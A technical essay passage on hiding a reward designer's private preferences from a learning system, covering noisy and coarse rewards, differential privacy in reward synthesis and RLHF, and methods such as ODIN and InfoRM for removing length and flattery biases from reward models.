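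These tolerance figures need caution. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier noise studies treat a checker's errors as independent, and examines 24,998 groups of eight answers sampled from live models. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between failures within groups of eight, though shared difficulty may account for part of it. At that correlation, eight errors average out about as well as 1.7 independent ones. The choice of model also matters. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at a 30% flip rate in Lv and colleagues' tests, but 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

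Lv and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a wrong answer often contains good reasoning, so rewarding it by mistake does little harm to a model that already reasons well. If so, their 40% figure reflects how little information such a model needs from the reward (random rewards can also improve some models). It would be a poor guide for teaching the eight layouts, because the learner starts with no information about them.

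### Fewer values, fewer bits

Coarsening permanently removes information from the reward, provided the learner can't recover it by combining many coarse rewards. A designer's full ranking of the eight layouts contains 15.3 bits of information. If she reveals only her favourite, she discloses 3 bits and withholds more than 12.

Between these extremes, she could run a knockout tournament, comparing layouts in pairs and keeping the winners until one is left. If the learner starts with no idea of her ranking, it can't predict any of the seven comparisons better than chance, so the tournament reveals 7 bits. Three of those bits identify the winner, and the other four come from matches between layouts that don't win the tournament.

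Finding the best of the eight layouts with certainty by comparing pairs takes at least seven comparisons, because seven layouts each have to lose at least once. But the order of the comparisons affects the leakage. Suppose she compares layouts 1 and 2, then compares each remaining layout in turn with the winner so far. The last layout has only a one-in-eight chance of beating the best of the first seven, so its defeat reveals little. The entropies of the seven comparisons add up to about 5.2 bits, almost 2 bits less than the 7 bits that seven evenly matched comparisons would leak.

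A pass mark can reveal even less. Suppose she passes her four favourite layouts and fails the other four. A learner that stops at its first pass receives about 1.7 bits on average and ends with a layout she is happy with. Under the same reward rule, a learner that tries all eight receives 6.1 bits, because it learns exactly which four she accepts.

### The price of a late pass or fail

Coarse rewards make the learner search. Suppose a design involves 20 choices with two options each, and the designer wants one of the $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible designs. If she says after each choice whether it was right, the learner can identify the design she wants after 20 answers. If she gives only a single pass or fail for the finished design, the learner has to try about half a million designs on average.

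Coarsening the feedback delays the learner but doesn't permanently hide this preference from it. The first failed design reveals almost nothing, and the learner can remain nearly ignorant for hundreds of thousands of trials, but once a design passes, it has all 20 bits, the same information it would have gained from 20 separate answers. Coarsening can permanently hide only what the task doesn't need, such as which of the wrong designs the reward designer dislikes most.

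She can choose something in between. With a pass or fail for each group of five choices, the learner can search all four groups at once, and each has only 32 possibilities. The general formula is $2^{20/m}$ possibilities per group for $m$ groups. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) finds a similar pattern in its theory of training runs cut into segments. When each segment earns only a binary reward, its performance bounds contain the factor

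$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $H$ is the length of the run, $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a step and $m$ is the number of segments. More segments therefore speed up learning a great deal. When each segment earns the sum of its rewards, more segments hardly help.

In the example with 20 choices, a sum is much more useful to the learner than a pass or fail. If the designer waits until the end but reports how many choices were right, the learner can change one choice at a time, check whether the total rises, and find all the right choices in about 20 designs. Each report can carry up to 4.4 bits, compared with at most 1 for a pass or fail. The long search here is therefore caused by the pass mark, and the delay does little harm.

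*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning can be harder when feedback comes only at the end of a run, using a problem that existing methods solve easily with rewards at each step. In the earlier three-state chain, a designer could hide her shaping by sending only totals, but doing so in a complicated environment may make the policy harder to train.

Language models can learn from a single pass-or-fail reward because they seldom start from scratch. A model that already makes each of the 20 choices correctly 90% of the time gets the whole design right, and passes, in about 12% of its attempts. In Rad and colleagues' equation, learning stops at $b = 1$, where the model never produces a right answer and so has nothing to reinforce. Coarsening therefore slows learning least when the model already has most of the skill.

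### Noise before or after a threshold

A designer who uses both noise and a pass mark has to decide which to apply first. Suppose she passes any layout that draws less than 2 watts. One layout draws 1.90 watts and another 1.98. Without noise, both always pass, so the learner gets the same reward for each.

Now suppose she adds fresh noise to the measurement before applying the pass mark, with a standard deviation of 0.1 watts. The more frugal layout passes 84% of the time and the other 58%. A learner that tries each layout often enough can estimate these rates and calculate the power figures from them. It can therefore detect a preference that the pass mark alone would hide. If she had applied the pass mark first and then flipped 30% of the results, both layouts would have passed 70% of the time, and the learner could have learned only that both are acceptable.

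The same thing happens when people compare two options. The Bradley–Terry model, which is common in training language models on human preferences, assumes that a person who values option A more than option B by an amount $d$ chooses A with probability

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

One can picture this as random noise added to $d$, followed by a threshold at zero. Flipping a perfect choice afterwards has a different effect:

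| Strength of preference, $d$ | A wins, with noise before the threshold | A wins, with 30% of choices flipped afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 70% |
| 1 | 73% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 70% |

Averaging the middle column recovers the strength of the preference, while averaging the last column recovers only its direction. Skalse and colleagues warn that, unlike Bradley–Terry noise, many other kinds of decision noise do not allow the strength to be recovered this way.

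For some tasks, the learner needs to know the strengths of the designer's preferences. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risk is worth taking if the prize is above 10. But perfect comparisons between finished runs always rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is 5 or 15. If the designer hides her strengths by flipping choices after the threshold, the learner can't tell whether to take the risk. When outcomes are certain, as with the eight layouts, she can hide the strengths without making the policy worse.

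Even with noise before the threshold, averaging can't recover everything. Bradley–Terry comparisons fix values only up to an added constant, and *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that they support meaningful comparisons only between options connected by similar comparisons. If a designer compares hearing-aid layouts with each other and tag layouts with each other, but never compares across the two kinds, the learner can't infer which kind she values more.

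The learner also has to know how noisy the choices are. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities can't separate how much someone values an option from how closely they paid attention and what they choose by default. A 73% preference could come from a value gap of 1 with full attention or a gap of 2 with half the attention. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same choices. A designer could use this by adding more noise to the comparisons she feels strongly about. If she scales the noise in proportion to the gap, every comparison gives the same percentage, as it does when she flips choices after the threshold.

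### Adding up a whole training run

If a fair pass/fail reward is flipped independently with probability $p$, it carries at most $1 - h(p)$ bits, where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This is about 0.12 bits at $p = 0.3$ and 0.03 at $p = 0.4$, but the total can grow with each reward. At $p = 0.4$, 100,000 rewards can carry up to 2,900 bits, while a designer who reveals her complete ranking of the eight layouts once, and then stops, releases 15.3. Only 3 of the 2,900 bits can concern which layout she wants, but the rest can reveal her other traits.

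The amount of information the rewards can carry also depends on how the errors are grouped. Suppose the learner submits eight answers at a time and the designer's flip rate is 30%. If she flips each reward independently, the eight rewards can carry at most about 0.95 bits. If she flips either all eight or none, they can carry up to about 7.1 bits, because the only uncertainty is whether she flipped the batch. Whole-group noise, which did the least damage to Plesner and colleagues' models, also hides the least information.

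Leaks from repeated questions are the easiest to prevent. The designer can store her noisy answer for each layout and return the same one whenever the learner asks again. This keeps the noise fixed instead of fresh, but lowers the maximum skill the learner can reach. The designer can also end training once the program is good enough, since further rewards can reveal facts the task never required. A formal guarantee such as differential privacy also has to account for repeated releases, however much noise it adds to each one.

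## Differential privacy for one designer and for many raters

Differential privacy limits how much a released result can depend on any one piece of private data. Researchers developed it for databases, where each person's record is a tiny part of the whole and useful statistics barely depend on it. Roughly the same is true when thousands of raters jointly shape a reward, but not when one designer writes the whole reward, because her private data is then the learner's task.

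### The definition

Let $M$ be a procedure that involves chance, such as a rule for adding noise to a reward. Call two inputs $x$ and $x'$ neighbours if $M$ should make them hard to tell apart. Then $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in O] + \delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely an output can become when one neighbour replaces the other. $\delta$ is roughly the probability that this limit fails, and people usually choose a tiny value such as 0.00001. The strictest version sets $\delta$ to zero.

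Take a rater who prefers one of two answers, A or B, and who reverses her vote with probability $p$ before sending it. A vote for A then arrives with probability $1-p$ if she prefers A and $p$ if she prefers B. The ratio between these is the $e^\varepsilon$ of the definition, so

$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

A flip rate of 30% gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.85. Seeing the vote multiplies an observer's odds on the rater's preference by at most $e^\varepsilon$, whatever the observer believed beforehand. An observer who starts at even odds can become at most 52.5% sure at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 73% at $\varepsilon = 1$, and 99.995% at $\varepsilon = 10$.

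The privacy guarantee for a given $\varepsilon$ depends on whether neighbours are two sets of ratings that differ in one person's vote, two reward functions that differ slightly in one entry, or any two reward functions.

### Noise, further processing and repeated releases

For numerical results, the usual tool is the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normally distributed noise. Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes*, use a version with standard deviation

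$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta}{2\varepsilon}\left(q + \sqrt{q^2 + 2\varepsilon}\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the sensitivity, the largest distance between the true results for two neighbours, and $q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\delta$.

Suppose a company counts how many of 10,000 raters prefer answer A and wants to publish the total. If one rater switches answers, the count changes by 1, so $\Delta = 1$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 4.4 votes, which changes the published share by about 0.04 percentage points. With only one rater, the count would be 0 or 1, and someone guessing it from the noisy total would be right about 55% of the time.

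Any further computation on a private result, called post-processing, is equally private as long as it doesn't use the original data again. Let $f$ be the further computation. The final output falls in a set $O$ exactly when $M$'s output falls in the set of values that $f$ sends to $O$, and the definition already covers that set. If a designer adds noise to her reward function once, before training, every policy that a learner derives from the noisy version has the same guarantee.

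Repeated releases from the same data weaken the guarantee. When two releases are independent, their probability ratios multiply, and $e^{\varepsilon_1}\times e^{\varepsilon_2} = e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}$, so the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. If the rater who flips 30% of her votes answers the same question ten times, with fresh randomness each time, her total $\varepsilon$ is about 8.5. Someone who guesses her true vote from the majority of those ten answers is right about 90% of the time, compared with 70% after one answer. If she stores her first answer and repeats it, the extra answers don't increase $\varepsilon$, because copying is post-processing.

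Privacy losses from releases about different people don't add up in this way. If a company divides its raters into two separate groups and uses $\varepsilon = 1$ for each, every rater still has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$.

### Ten thousand raters and one designer

Now suppose nobody trusts the company, so each of its 10,000 raters flips her own vote with a known probability before sending it. The raters are a random sample from a public in which 60% prefer answer A. Because the company knows the flip probability, it can correct for the flips on average and estimate the share of the public that prefers A.

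Compare this with the designer who wants one of eight layouts and treats any two possible preferences as neighbours. For each layout, the learner must be nearly as likely to pick it when she wants something else as when she wants it. Summing over the eight layouts gives a limit on how often the learner can be right, averaged over designers:

$$\text{success rate} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+7}.$$

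| $\varepsilon$ | Each rater flips her vote | Standard error in the public's estimated preference, in points | Highest success rate with one designer's layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 10.0 | 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 2.0 | 19.1% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 1.1 | 28.0% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 0.6 | 51.4% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.5 | 95.5% |

At $\varepsilon = 1$, the company can barely tell how any one rater voted but can be confident that the public prefers A. More raters would improve the estimate. The designer has no other people's answers to average with her own, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ she gets a program that picks the wrong layout at least 72% of the time.

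A 90% success rate requires an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 63 \approx 4.14$. The message that is correct nine times in ten and meets Fano's minimum of 2.25 bits has exactly this $\varepsilon$, so differential privacy does not let the designer avoid the earlier bound.

However, $\varepsilon$ and leakage can rank noise rules differently. Under the earlier fixed noise with a 10% flip rate, two designers with different favourites differ in two entries, so the probability ratio can reach $9\times 9 = 81$. The resulting $\varepsilon$ of 4.39 is worse than the message's $\varepsilon$, even though fixed noise leaks fewer bits (1.87). This can happen because leakage averages over outcomes, while $\varepsilon$ depends on the most revealing outcome, however rare.

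### A goal that stands out from the noise

A designer can get a better-looking result by choosing a narrower set of neighbours. Benvenuti and colleagues added noise to reward functions before a planning program used them. In one example, two agents move around a 4×4 grid and should end up in the same corner. Each agent's reward function has 1,280 entries, one for every combination of the two positions and its own five moves. Every entry is −1 except the one for staying put when both agents are in the corner, which is 5 in one version and 50 in another.

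Two reward functions are neighbours here if they differ in a single entry by at most 2. Benvenuti and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of noisy rewards at each privacy level and measured how much of the true reward the resulting policies lost. They call this loss the "cost of privacy". *Privacy-Preserving Policy Synthesis in Markov Decision Processes* (Gohari, Hale and Topcu, 2020) introduced the measure for a different problem, hiding how an environment behaves.

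At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the average loss was 108% with a goal reward of 5 and 1.5% with a goal reward of 50. A loss above 100% means the total reward fell below zero, which is possible because every step away from the goal subtracts 1. At $\varepsilon = 1.3$, the loss with a goal reward of 5 was about 5%, which Benvenuti and colleagues take as a sign that privacy and performance are compatible.

The size of the gap between the goal and the other entries explains the difference. The noise in two entries differs by a random amount with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so a goal that leads a rival by $g$ stays ahead of it with probability

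$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The goal's lead is 6 in one version and 51 in the other. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Benvenuti and colleagues get probabilities of 0.6261 and 0.9969.

They present these figures as upper bounds on the probability that the goal remains the largest entry, because the formula compares it with only one other entry. When the goal is compared with all 1,279 other entries, the same noise leaves it the largest in an agent's list about 0.3% of the time if its reward is 5, and about 70% of the time if its reward is 50. The plan often still works when another entry becomes the largest, because the planner averages the two agents' rewards, which cancels some of the noise, and because a high reward adds little in a place where the agents can't stay to collect it.

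The paper says neighbours differ by at most 2 in this example, but both printed probabilities match noise for a limit of 1, with $\delta = 0.1$. A limit of 2 with the same $\delta$ would lower the probabilities to about 0.56 and 0.91.

The 0.9969 also measures how visible the goal is. Suppose an onlooker obtains one agent's noisy reward function and knows that the goal is equally likely to be in either of two places. Her best strategy is to choose the place with the higher reward, and she is right with probability 0.9969. Both she and the agents can find the goal because its reward usually stays higher than the other place's despite the noise.

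Formally, this doesn't violate the guarantee, which never covered the goal's location. Moving the goal changes two entries by 51 each. Covering that change in steps of 2 takes 52 steps, which raises $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 5.2. The failure allowance $\delta$ also grows. If it starts at 0.1, it passes 1 after eight steps, and the guarantee then no longer excludes any outcome.

To hide the goal's location at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, a designer would instead need noise with a standard deviation of about 950. The goal would then beat any single rival only 51.5% of the time, and the agents would wander almost as if they had no goal.

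The small guarantee may still be useful. A designer who gives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and an extra 1 or 2 for some private preference can make the extra reward hard to detect while the policy still learns to reach the goal. Whether the policy becomes less competent depends on whether the extra reward was part of the task.

### Who sees the true reward

Benvenuti and colleagues aim to protect rewards from onlookers, but one of their methods also hides the exact rewards from the planning program, because each agent adds noise to its own rewards before sending them. In the other method, the planner receives the true rewards and adds noise after combining them. Each agent's entry appears in the combined reward once for every combination of the other agents' moves, so this method needs far more noise. With ten agents and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 66,174,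 compared with 2.524 when the agents add it themselves.

Their planner knows the rules of the environment and receives a complete, if noisy, reward function. They leave trial-and-error learning to future work.

In another of their examples, a vehicle's guidance system has the true target throughout. The vehicle follows waypoints planned from a noisy reward until it is within 80 km of the target, then uses the true location to head straight for it. Without noise, an adversary who tracked the vehicle's motion identified the target when the vehicle was still 101.5 km away. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the vehicle got 54 km closer on average before the adversary identified the target.

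### An attack that ignored epsilon

Earlier work on private reinforcement learning often added noise during training, after the learner had received the reward. In 2019, Wang and Hegde proposed one such method for Q-learning, which repeatedly revises its estimates of how good each action is. Their method aims to protect the estimates themselves by repeatedly adding a random function to them.

In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (2021), Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues tested whether methods of this kind also protect the reward. They built 24 maps in FrozenLake, a grid game in which an agent crosses slippery ice, avoiding holes, to find a goal. Half the maps were 5×5 and half were 10×10. They trained policies with eight private algorithms, including Wang and Hegde's, at eight values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 10 and also with no privacy. They repeated everything ten times.

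They then acted as the attacker, using inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct a reward from the finished policy and the rules of the map. They measured its distance from the true reward in four ways. The error showed no clear trend with $\varepsilon$ for any algorithm or distance measure, and it was similar with no privacy, although a more private policy should lead to a worse reconstruction. For Wang and Hegde's method, the error did not change with $\varepsilon$ at all, and the policies performed much worse than the rest.

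Prakash and colleagues conclude that training the policy privately does not protect the reward. That may be right, but the flat lines have another possible explanation. In their private version of value iteration, a method that computes a policy from known rules, the noise was about ten thousand times larger at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ than at $\varepsilon = 10$. If the extra noise made no difference to the attack, either it had little effect on the policies or the attack recovered little even when the noise was small.

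In the displayed examples, the attack found a wall of obstacles on one map and the blocks of high reward on another, though it also marked a dead end as rewarding. It used a single method that picks one of the many rewards that fit a policy, so the error could be large even for a perfectly informative policy. Attacking policies trained on unrelated rewards would have been a useful control, because it would show how large the error is when the policy contains no information about the intended reward.

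The choice of algorithm seemed to affect reconstruction error more than $\varepsilon$ did. Policies from deep Q-networks, which store their estimates in a neural network, gave the largest errors and those from value iteration the smallest, although the policies performed similarly in the game.

Prakash and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation as the one on the 4×4 grid. Their neighbouring reward functions differ by a total distance of at most 1, so an attacker who recovers the rough layout of a map hasn't necessarily broken the guarantee. The experiment also doesn't test hiding the reward from the learner. In their value iteration, for instance, the program reads the true reward at every update and then adds noise to the result.

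### Learning from many people's preferences

Differential privacy suits raters' votes much better, and recent work has focused on where to add the noise. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They assume everyone can see the prompt and both answers, and protect only which answer the rater preferred. Neighbours are therefore two copies of the same example with opposite votes.

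A vote has a surprisingly narrow effect on training. Let $z$ measure how much training has shifted the model towards answer A and away from answer B, and let $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The gradient, which tells the training program how to adjust the model's parameters, is

$$-(1-s(z))\,\nabla z \quad\text{for a vote for A,}\qquad s(z)\,\nabla z \quad\text{for a vote for B.}$$

Both are multiples of $\nabla z$, which depends on the text and the current model but not on the vote. Even in a model with billions of parameters, the vote determines only how far the update moves along one line, and in which direction.

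General-purpose private training adds noise in every direction, though most directions reveal nothing about the vote. Jiang and colleagues add it only along this line, by randomly rescaling the training objective for each example in a way that keeps the average update correct. Flipping votes without a correction biases the update. They report better results than other private methods on Llama, Pythia and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and say that privacy caused no notable loss of quality. The guarantee still weakens with each pass over the same votes, so three passes with fresh noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ add up to $\varepsilon = 3$.

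The 2025 paper *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* reports a larger drop in performance. On conversations with an AI assistant, its private method had a win rate of 0.530 on held-out preferences at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 0.554 at 0.5 and 0.607 at 2, while DPO without privacy reached 0.704. Part of this gap may come from the method, because it also makes cautious corrections that DPO doesn't. But a win rate near one half is unsurprising at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, because a rater who protects her vote by randomly flipping it has to flip it 47.5% of the time.

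A question can reveal private information even when the rater's vote is hidden. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks about changing his medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease. The question could identify him whichever answer he prefers, so Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt and both answers. Similarly, if a company sends only questions about tax law, the questions reveal what the model is for, however noisy the votes are.

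Cho and Sun add noise only while training the reward model. A public language model then generates several candidate answers, and the private reward model selects one. This step causes no further privacy loss because post-processing preserves differential privacy. The design also keeps the raw votes away from the language model.

They prove that the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most about

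$$\frac{\eta d}{n} + \frac{\eta d}{n^2\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features the reward model uses, and $\eta$ controls how far the policy may move from the public model. The left-hand term is the ordinary cost of learning from limited data, and the right-hand term is the cost of privacy. Doubling the number of comparisons halves the ordinary cost but divides the privacy cost by four. The ratio of the privacy cost to the ordinary cost is $1/(n\varepsilon^2)$, which is 1/8,000 for 32,000 comparisons at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. They also prove that, with enough data, no private method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

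They trained on 32,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and held back 8,000 for testing. Their private reward model matched the rater's choice in 58.9% of the test pairs at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and 59.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$. Two methods that add noise while training the language model itself scored between 51.9% and 53.0%, barely better than chance.

This comparison favours their method in some respects. They scored the reward model by the rewards it gave and the other methods by the probabilities the language model assigned to each answer. Their reward model also had only 2,049 adjustable parameters, while the private DPO baseline had 102,400, and noise does more damage when there are more parameters. The comparison includes no non-private results, so it doesn't show how much privacy reduced accuracy. The small gain from relaxing $\varepsilon$ suggests that most of the remaining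 error came from the simple reward model, which is also Cho and Sun's explanation.

Their simulations show the effect of noise reaching the policy more directly. With 1,000 comparisons, $\varepsilon = 1$ and a policy that had to stay close to its starting point, private DPO ended almost five times as far from the best policy as an untrained one. Cho and Sun's method closed more than half the gap. With only 100 comparisons and a policy that could move further, private DPO did better than their method, because errors in a poorly trained reward model had more influence.

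In one example, the private reward model learned the raters' shared preference despite the noise and without depending much on any one of their records. A user asks for the phone number of a company's chief executive, and the raters prefer an answer that declines. The model picked an invented phone number when it had two or four candidate answers to choose from, but picked a refusal each time it had eight or more.

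### One person with many votes

These guarantees usually cover one record, and a person may contribute many. If a rater supplies 100 comparisons at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ each, her total $\varepsilon$ can reach 50, which is no protection in practice. To keep her total at 0.5 by flipping votes, she would have to flip 49.9% of them. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) criticises existing methods because either their guarantees weaken as people contribute more or they add so much noise that the model performs worse.

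In the extreme case, a single designer would write all 32,000 comparisons, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ for each would add up to $\varepsilon = 16,000$ for her. More comparisons would improve the policy by making her preferences clearer.

Many companies that use thousands of raters are in a position close to a single designer's, since they write the instructions the raters follow. Suppose a company tells every rater to prefer answers that recommend its own products. Differential privacy can hide whether any particular rater obeyed, but the instruction influences nearly all the votes, so it remains visible as a shared preference. Gohari and colleagues note that differential privacy may still pass on aggregate statistics, which is usually the point of using it, but here the aggregate reveals what the company wants.

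## Style and identity in the rewards that train language models

Differential privacy can hide one rater's vote, but if most raters like long answers, the reward still reflects that preference. Researchers have spent several years trying to remove such preferences from rewards, mostly to improve language models rather than to protect privacy. Their experiments are still useful evidence on whether a designer can remove incidental content from a reward learned from people.

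### How a reward model picks up taste

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. It learns from raters' choices between two answers to the same question. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between the two answers' scores determines $P$, the probability of the rater's choice, and the loss on the pair is $-\ln P$. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training reduces the total loss, and the data don't include the raters' reasons, so the model comes to rely on anything that helps predict their choices.

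Length is the best-studied example. *ODIN* (2024), a paper by researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, used OpenAssistant, a public collection of human-written and human-rated conversations. Raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of its test pairs. Some of this preference is reasonable, since longer answers tend to contain more detail. But a reward model given only which answer was longer would minimise its loss by scoring the longer one $\ln(0.66/0.34) \approx 0.66$ higher.

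Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the taste. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy when training also penalises straying from the original model:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/k}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $k$ is the strength of the penalty. If $k = 0.1$ and the original model is equally likely to write either of two answers that differ only in length, a reward 0.66 higher for the longer answer makes the best policy write it about 760 times as often as the shorter one. Real training doesn't reach that ratio, but it can still turn a mild preference among raters into a conspicuous tendency in the policy.

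Raters' liking for bullet points, a confident tone or agreement with the user can enter the reward in the same way.

### Splitting off length

The ODIN method gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$, which it computes from the same internal features. During training, their sum has to predict the raters' choices. An extra term in the loss,

$$|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L),$$

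pushes the correlation $\rho$ between the quality score and the answer's length $L$ towards zero and the correlation between the length score and $L$ towards one. Another term pushes the two outputs to use different directions in the feature space. The researchers then throw the length score away and train the policy on quality alone.

They trained the reward model on 22,065 comparisons. One measure of rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while agreement with the raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The picture changes when the test pairs are split by which answer the raters chose. (The last column follows from the other two and the 66% figure.)

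| Reward model | Agrees with raters who chose the longer answer | Agrees with raters who chose the shorter answer | Prefers the longer answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| ODIN, quality score only | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |

The quality score has almost no correlation with length, yet it favours the longer answer in 73% of pairs, more often than the raters did. This is probably because ODIN measures the correlation across answers to many different questions, whereas each pair contains two answers to the same question. A score can be unrelated to length across the whole collection and still favour the longer answer within a pair. Someone who wanted to hide the raters' preference for longer answers would therefore be wrong to rely on the near-zero correlation.

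The loss of accuracy is small here, but it would be larger for a much better reward model. A reward model that ignored length completely would pick the longer answer half the time. The raters picked it 66% of the time, so the model's choice would differ from theirs in at least 16% of pairs, which caps its accuracy at 84%. Both reward models are well below that cap, so their other errors hide most of the loss from ignoring length.

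Policies trained with ODIN kept their skill. The model scored 49.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before reinforcement learning and between 49.8% and 49.9% afterwards. Eight college students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from ODIN-trained policies to those from policies trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty.

### What a bottleneck throws away

ODIN works on a trait that someone has named and can measure. A designer may not know all her tastes, so a method that removed irrelevant information without needing a list of traits would be more useful. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to build one in *InfoRM* with an information bottleneck, which forces the reward model to compress each answer before scoring it.

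Their reward model works in stages. An encoder reads the answer and outputs the mean and spread of a set of random numbers (128 worked best). The model draws the numbers at random from that distribution, and a small network computes the reward from them alone. Writing $X$ for the pair of answers, $Z$ for their codes and $Y$ for the rater's choice, training aims to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z\mid Y).$$

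The first term rewards codes that predict the choice. The second subtracts $\beta$ for each bit the codes carry about the answers beyond what the choice reveals. Nobody can compute this penalty directly for long texts, so Miao and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, the average distance between each answer's code distribution and one fixed distribution. An encoder that gave every answer that fixed distribution would have a penalty of zero, but its codes would carry no information about the answers.

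The first test of InfoRM used a large reward model in place of human raters, with 25% of its choices deliberately mislabelled. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's true score rose and then fell during training. With InfoRM, it kept rising. This is good evidence that InfoRM's bottleneck handles noise, but it can't show that the bottleneck removes a rater's taste, because the experiment treats the stand-in's preferences as the truth.

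GPT-4 judged the answers in tests with real human comparisons. On questions from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, it preferred the InfoRM-trained policy's answer in 54.5% of cases and the ordinary policy's in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. The InfoRM answers were also much shorter. Miao and colleagues comment that length alone, unlike detail, is not relevant to what people want.

A successor paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), compares the accuracy of InfoRM and an ordinary reward model on four language models. On test data like the training data, InfoRM gained only 0.3 points on average and did slightly worse with two of the four. On other benchmarks it gained about 2 points on average. One would expect this if the bottleneck had dropped quirks of the training set, and the bottleneck seems to have barely hurt accuracy.

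It didn't drop everything, since the policy's win rate on questions about harmful requests still declined late in training. Miao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for answers whose codes lie far from those of the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty helped, but it also pulls the policy back towards the earlier model's style, which matters to someone trying to hide a style.

The objective explains why noise is easier to remove than taste. Suppose the code can record, for each pair, which of the two answers has some feature. Each record takes one bit, and the features are independent. Recording a feature improves the objective only if it improves prediction of the choice by more than $\beta$ bits.

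| Feature recorded | How often raters choose the answer that has it | Gain, in bits | Cost, in bits | Worth recording if $\beta$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant quirk | 50% | 0 | 1 | never |
| Cites a source | 60% | 0.029 | 0.971 | 0.030 |
| Is longer | 66% | 0.075 | 0.925 | 0.081 |
| Agrees with the user | 90% | 0.531 | 0.469 | 1.13 |

(Apart from the 66%, the percentages are invented. The thresholds aren't comparable with the $\beta$ of 0.1 that worked best for Miao and colleagues, because their training uses an approximate objective.)

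At $\beta = 0.05$, the code drops the quirk and the citation but keeps length and flattery. As $\beta$ increases, the code loses the citation before it loses length. The objective accounts for how well a feature predicts the preference, but not for whether the feature is a good reason to prefer an answer. A strong shared taste predicts preferences very well.

InfoRM could shorten the answers because features in real text aren't independent. If raters like detail and detailed answers happen to be long, a code that records detail gains little by also recording length, so the bottleneck can drop length. If raters like length for its own sake, the code will keep it. A bottleneck is therefore good at removing noise and redundant features, but it will usually keep a designer's taste because that taste is neither.

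### Naming the trait

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make the same objection to InfoRM, that general compression can't guarantee the removal of a bias when nothing in the objective mentions it. Their method, DIR, mentions it. If $b$ is the unwanted attribute, such as which answer is longer, they maximise

$$I(\text{prediction};\,\text{answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{prediction};\,b).$$

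This is close to the privacy funnel, with the raters' choices as the task and $b$ as the trait to hide. Li and colleagues estimate the unwanted information by training a second network to guess $b$ from the reward model's internal state, and they penalise the reward model when the guesses succeed. Unlike ODIN's correlation, this method can detect nonlinear relationships. They report that it reduced biases towards length, flattery and format while improving the policy on several benchmarks. As with any adversarial test, a guessing network that is too weak will miss some of the information.

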